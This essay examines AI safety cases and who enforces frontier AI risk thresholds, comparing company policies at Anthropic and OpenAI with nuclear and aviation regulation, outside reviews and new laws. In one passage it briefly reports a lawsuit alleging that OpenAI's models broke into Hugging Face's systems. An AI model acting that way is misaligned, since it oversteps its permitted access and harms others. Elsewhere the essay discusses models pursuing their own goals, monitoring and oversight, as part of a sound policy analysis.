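Safety engineers have seen the procedure fail. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft that already had a safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod Review (2009), led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown successfully for about 30 years. They treated the work largely as paperwork and failed to recognise how dangerous it was that fuel could reach a very hot pipe.

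An AI developer that argues from a lack of serious incidents would be making the same mistake with much less experience to draw on. Feakins and colleagues call the result "paper safety", and worry that AI researchers are heading towards it. They think these researchers have borrowed the name, diagrams and reputation of safety cases, but have largely left out the work before and after the release decision. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds at it are only one step. Many AI safety cases instead start with a finished model and argue that testers found nothing wrong.

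Feakins and colleagues' example covers help with weapons of mass destruction and deceptive behaviour by the model. For each, it calls for evidence from development, release and later monitoring, which would catch more problems than a test at the end. But the top claim, that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", has no probability, so a reviewer would still have to decide how much doubt to accept.

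Some critics within AI safety go further. Ryan Greenblatt, cited by Feakins and colleagues, thinks that safety cases distort developers' thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that collecting evidence about risk is the purpose of a proper safety case. Other critics fear that testing could stop once a case has passed. Feakins and colleagues answer that military engineers keep reassessing a system until it goes out of service. Both replies describe good practice, but the Nimrod case shows that organisations don't always follow it. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

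One remedy, suggested by some AI researchers, is to pair each safety case with a "risk case" that sets out why the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that the risk case's inventors meant it to replace safety cases and that the Ministry of Defence rejected the idea. But OpenAI's dissent report serves a similar purpose, and the Nimrod's reviewers might have benefited from one.

The older methods may also transfer poorly to AI. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system and specifying the conditions in which it will operate. They usually concentrate on intended use, not on attacks. That boundary is much harder to draw around an AI agent that can browse the web, write its own software and direct other agents. Long concludes that anyone who applies these methods to advanced AI soon runs into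 unsolved scientific problems.

### More confidence than the evidence allows

Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five companies' frameworks, the newest from March 2025, and objected that the wording was too certain. Anthropic wrote, for example, that one set of protections "is appropriate" for all its current models, when the evidence justified saying only that the company believed it was. What testers manage to get a model to do is a lower bound on its ability, but several frameworks treated it as the model's actual limit. None of the frameworks specified how much remaining risk was acceptable.

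Part of this criticism is now out of date, because Anthropic's Risk Reports must discuss the risk that remains after safeguards. The company's policy still does not require what Collman and colleagues most want, which is a probability, including for dangers nobody has thought of yet. An outsider could not check such a figure directly, but could compare it with later events. If a company put the chance of a serious surprise at 1% a year and then had three in one year, its estimate would almost certainly be wrong.

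Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. He expects that auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgement while under heavy pressure to let development continue, so dangerous models would go ahead with "a stamp of approval". The objection is strongest for claims about a model's aims. It has less force against a claim that a model lacks an ability, because a single successful attack can disprove that claim.

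As a stopgap, Westover suggests rules that need no safety argument, such as barring companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research. An inspector could check this by comparing two dates, but the rule would delay harmless and dangerous models equally.

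## Who judges the result, and what a failure must trigger

A failed safety test makes no difference unless someone has the authority to declare the failure and the company must then act on it. In nuclear power and aviation, a regulator has that authority and can keep a reactor shut down or an aircraft on the ground. AI developers mostly judge themselves. They run or commission the tests, decide what the results mean, and can rewrite the criterion afterwards. Outside reviewers and new laws have begun to limit this freedom, but the new American state laws do not require developers to get approval before releasing a model.

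### What a regulator can do

An American company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to run a reactor, and the licence sets deadlines for dealing with faults. Under the NRC's standard technical specifications for Westinghouse reactors, a plant with a broken emergency diesel generator normally has 72 hours to repair it. If the repair takes longer, the operators must stop the reactor within six hours and cool it down within 36 hours, even if they think the fault is harmless. A company that considers 72 hours too short can ask the NRC to amend its licence, but the old deadline applies until the NRC agrees. The NRC also stations its own inspectors at every plant.

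Airlines cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design. But the FAA relies heavily on the manufacturer's expertise and lets some of the manufacturer's employees do certification work on its behalf. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, investigators criticised how much of this work the FAA had left to Boeing. Congress then tightened the FAA's control over these employees. An AI regulator would face a worse version of this problem, because most people who understand the newest models work for the companies that build them. Despite its reliance on Boeing, the FAA still had the power to ground the 737 MAX, and did so for 20 months.

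### Who decides at an AI company

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then report their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can appoint some of the company's directors and whose members own no shares in it. The officer also decides what the policy means when its wording is unclear. At least 200 employees see each Risk Report without redactions, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. About once a year, an outside party checks whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions about risk were right.

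OpenAI's chief executive can reject the advice of the company's Safety Advisory Group, although the board can reverse that decision. In both companies, the people who make the final decision are therefore also responsible for their company's commercial success.

Those people can also be stricter than their policy requires. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive presents the company's recent steps as voluntary. The policy has no test for ending a voluntary pause, so Anthropic can also decide when to resume.

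The policy's deadlines mostly concern documents. If Anthropic determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The policy sets no deadline for putting stronger protections in place. Some of the company's safety goals have target dates, but they are not binding, and Anthropic decides whether it has met them. It did so for its jailbreak-finding goal, which Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists as completed.

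In a filing of 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research but was still "evaluating the implications". Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A reactor operator in a similar position would already have a list of required actions and a time limit for each.

Severe consequences create a different problem when the company judges its own models. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, crossing a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. As GovAI explains, this gave the company a reason not to declare that it had crossed one. Anthropic responded by softening the consequences. Another solution would be to keep them and let somebody else decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

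### Changing the criterion

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and list the changes. The company therefore can't rewrite the policy secretly, but it can still change a threshold that a model is about to cross.

That possibility arose in February 2026. At the time, one of Anthropic's thresholds was a model's ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. If a model crossed it, the company had to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that this was getting harder to rule out. Two weeks later, version 3 of the policy removed both the threshold and the requirement.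 Anthropic had other reasons for the rewrite, and its Risk Reports cover some of the same ground, but a nuclear plant's operator could not have dropped a limit that the plant was close to breaching.

In July 2026, Anthropic changed what counts as crossing its replacement threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Suppose slower growth in computing power would have halved the pace, but AI tools doubled it back to its old speed. Half of the progress would then be due to AI, but the revision makes clear that this would not meet the threshold, which is meant to detect progress that keeps accelerating. The clarification is reasonable, but Anthropic made it when its models were already close to the threshold. An outside body with the power to approve changes could have asked whether the company would have made the same revision a year earlier.

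### When a competitor goes first

Some frameworks let a company weaken its safeguards because of what its competitors do. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in 2024, was broader and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic would also urge the US government to act.

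The current policy reverses the starting point. Anthropic used to promise demanding safeguards that it could lower if competitors lagged behind. It now promises less, and an appendix lists three situations in which it will do more:

- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
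- If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but it may not delay.

An outsider would find it hard to show that any of these duties applied. The first two depend on evidence about competitors' unreleased models, and Anthropic decides whether that evidence is clear or strong enough. The first duty also ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second doesn't apply if even one competitor lacks adequate protections. If four competitors had such models, and each independently had an 80% chance of adequate protections, the chance that all four had them would be only 41%.

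OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards to follow a less careful competitor, provided it stays more protective than that competitor and judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards let through 2% of the potential harm and the competitor's let through 10%. OpenAI could then loosen its safeguards until they let through 9%, so the competitor would in effect set OpenAI's standard.

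The companies' reason is that restraint by one developer may not reduce the total risk. Anterola and colleagues quote a similar statement from Google DeepMind, which expects its framework to protect society effectively only if "all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". This reasoning is often correct for misuse. If criminals can choose among five equally capable models and one has no safeguards, strengthening the other four will do little to prevent misuse.

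The argument is weaker for accidents with a company's own models. If two developers each have a 1% chance of losing control of a model this year and one of them stops, the chance of at least one such accident falls from about 2% to 1%. This benefit remains even if the other developer is careless, though it could shrink if that developer gains customers and moves faster as a result. A clause about competitors should therefore specify which dangers it covers.

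Anthropic has one procedural safeguard against misusing the argument. If a comparison with competitors plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report. The company's own staff would normally judge whether the role was major.

### What outside reviewers have found

Anthropic must get an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report only if it has concluded that a model in the report crosses its threshold for AI research. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the trust can each decide that a report counts as heavily redacted. The trust can also request a review in other cases.

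The written rules for these reviews are strict. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. They see every section of the report with almost no redactions and have 30 days to comment in public. They must keep confidential information secret but are otherwise free to criticise the company. The trust must approve the choice of reviewer.

METR has published several pieces of work on Anthropic's models since September 2026, under different terms.

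| METR's work | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release test of Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Mostly information from Anthropic, plus ten business days with the model | Could review and edit the summary |
| Review of the Risk Report's section on misaligned models, October | The internal Risk Report only | Could redact or block it |
| Review of the section on automated AI research, November | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Could redact information that was not public |

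For the September test, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks from Anthropic, sent the company a questionnaire and interviewed one employee. METR was not paid and approved the final text. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. Anthropic made no redactions, and its comments did not change their conclusions. But a reader can trust a review more if the company could not have blocked it. By November the terms had improved, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

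In its public Risk Report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The November review revealed that the private version was less certain, as Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

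This does not show that Anthropic broke its policy. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by 15 July, the date the report describes. The review showed the public how close the decision had been, but it came out 113 days after that date, which is a long time if progress is running at nearly twice its old pace. Anthropic also has no duty to change a decision when a reviewer disagrees.

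The August *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026) includes another kind of review, in which Claude assesses Anthropic's argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misaligned behaviour. Claude may find mistakes that people missed, but it is hardly an independent judge of whether Claude is safe.

Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access similar to an employee's. Like the NRC's inspectors, they can see problems as they develop, without waiting for a finished report. But the inspectors work for an agency that can order a plant to shut down.

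### What the laws add

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and give them 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

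The European Union has given officials the most power to overrule a company. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also conduct its own evaluation of a model and order the company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. These powers are weaker than licensing, because a company can release a model before the Commission has examined it.

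*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends California's approach. Under SB 53, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and officials check what they disclose. The paper argues that detailed rules may soon be out of date, but that waiting leaves the public exposed. It calls on California to build its capacity for independent assessment, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

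Building that capacity will be hard because few people have the expertise. One of the co-authors has since joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI. Another co-author now works for California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

### Do fines reward vague wording?

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own frameworks could encourage them to promise less. Suppose one company promises that its model will answer fewer than 5% of dangerous questions, and another promises to keep risk "acceptable". If both models answer 6%, the first company has broken its promise and may be fined. The second probably hasn't done anything a court could call a breach, although its model is no safer.

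The evidence that this happens is mixed. xAI dropped its limit of 1 in 20 six months after SB 53 took effect, which fits the argument. But Anthropic replaced some of its fixed numbers with general requirements in October 2024, before any of the three state laws existed and almost two years before the European Commission could impose fines. Companies therefore have other reasons to prefer flexible wording.

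Companies can also separate their ambitious promises from their legal ones. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a second framework to comply with the new laws. If a court treats only the second document as the framework SB 53 requires, a company could break a promise in the first without breaching its legal duty to follow the second.

A $1 million fine gives a company little reason to change its behavior. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 26 minutes. The maximum European fine for the same company would be $600 million, which could influence how it behaves and how carefully it words its promises.

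Several legal duties limit the advantage of vague wording because they apply whatever a framework promises. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also requires frameworks to cover certain subjects, including how the company defines and assesses its thresholds, and gives the company 30 days to publish its reasons for any material change. Regulators could insist on more detail, and *Trust but Verify* treats the amount of detail as one of California's main choices. In Illinois, auditors could report that a promise was too vague to check.

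People who are harmed can also sue. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that a class action accused OpenAI of violating a law on computer access and fraud after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Careful wording in OpenAI's framework would not be an obvious defence.

Securities law may already have produced better disclosure than the frameworks have. Companies that sell shares to the public can be liable for misleading investors. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened, and on 10 November it disclosed that it had met its threshold. The company told investors about the threshold before it made any separate public announcement, though Zinner's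 comparison of the three filings doesn't prove that fear of investor lawsuits caused the changes.

### Proposals for common thresholds

Anterola and colleagues argue that vague thresholds let a company weaken its standards while appearing to keep the same commitments as its competitors, which puts pressure on the others to follow. They propose a common minimum threshold and a common way to measure it, and would let any company adopt stricter limits. No company could then gain an advantage by writing a weaker threshold.

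For cyberattacks and AI research, their proposal specifies a quantity, a limit, and much of the test's conditions and procedure. The confidence requirement for cyberattacks has no practical effect because a single successful attack always satisfies it. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to set a limit. They also leave the sixth part of the criterion open because no institution yet has the power to audit every company and impose consequences.

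The White House has concentrated on who does the checking. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a two-page accord with President Trump. The accord calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. These companies should monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to check it again, and have an independent board committee make sure somebody fixes the problems.

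The accord therefore covers part of the procedure and part of the decision, but it sets no common quantity, limit or level of confidence. An auditor could confirm that a company's controls work as intended even if the company chose to accept a high risk. The accord also creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

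Amodei wants legislation to go further. His five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on speed to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and a slower pace at the frontier. The evaluators would help with the test procedure, and the speed limit could provide a measurable quantity and a threshold if lawmakers specified them. GovAI had responded to version 3 by arguing that Anthropic should push harder for regulation if it believed one company's restraint achieved little. Amodei partly addresses that criticism in his essay.

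Agreement in Congress looks distant. According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework in June 2026, the same week as a bipartisan draft bill. By the end of September, House Speaker Mike Johnson was describing consensus as "elusive".

The companies could make progress without Congress because the accord commits them to meet regularly and agree on standards. They could adopt the thresholds of Anterola and colleagues and have the accord's outside auditors apply them. This would give the auditors a common standard, but a company that failed the audit would still answer mainly to its own board.
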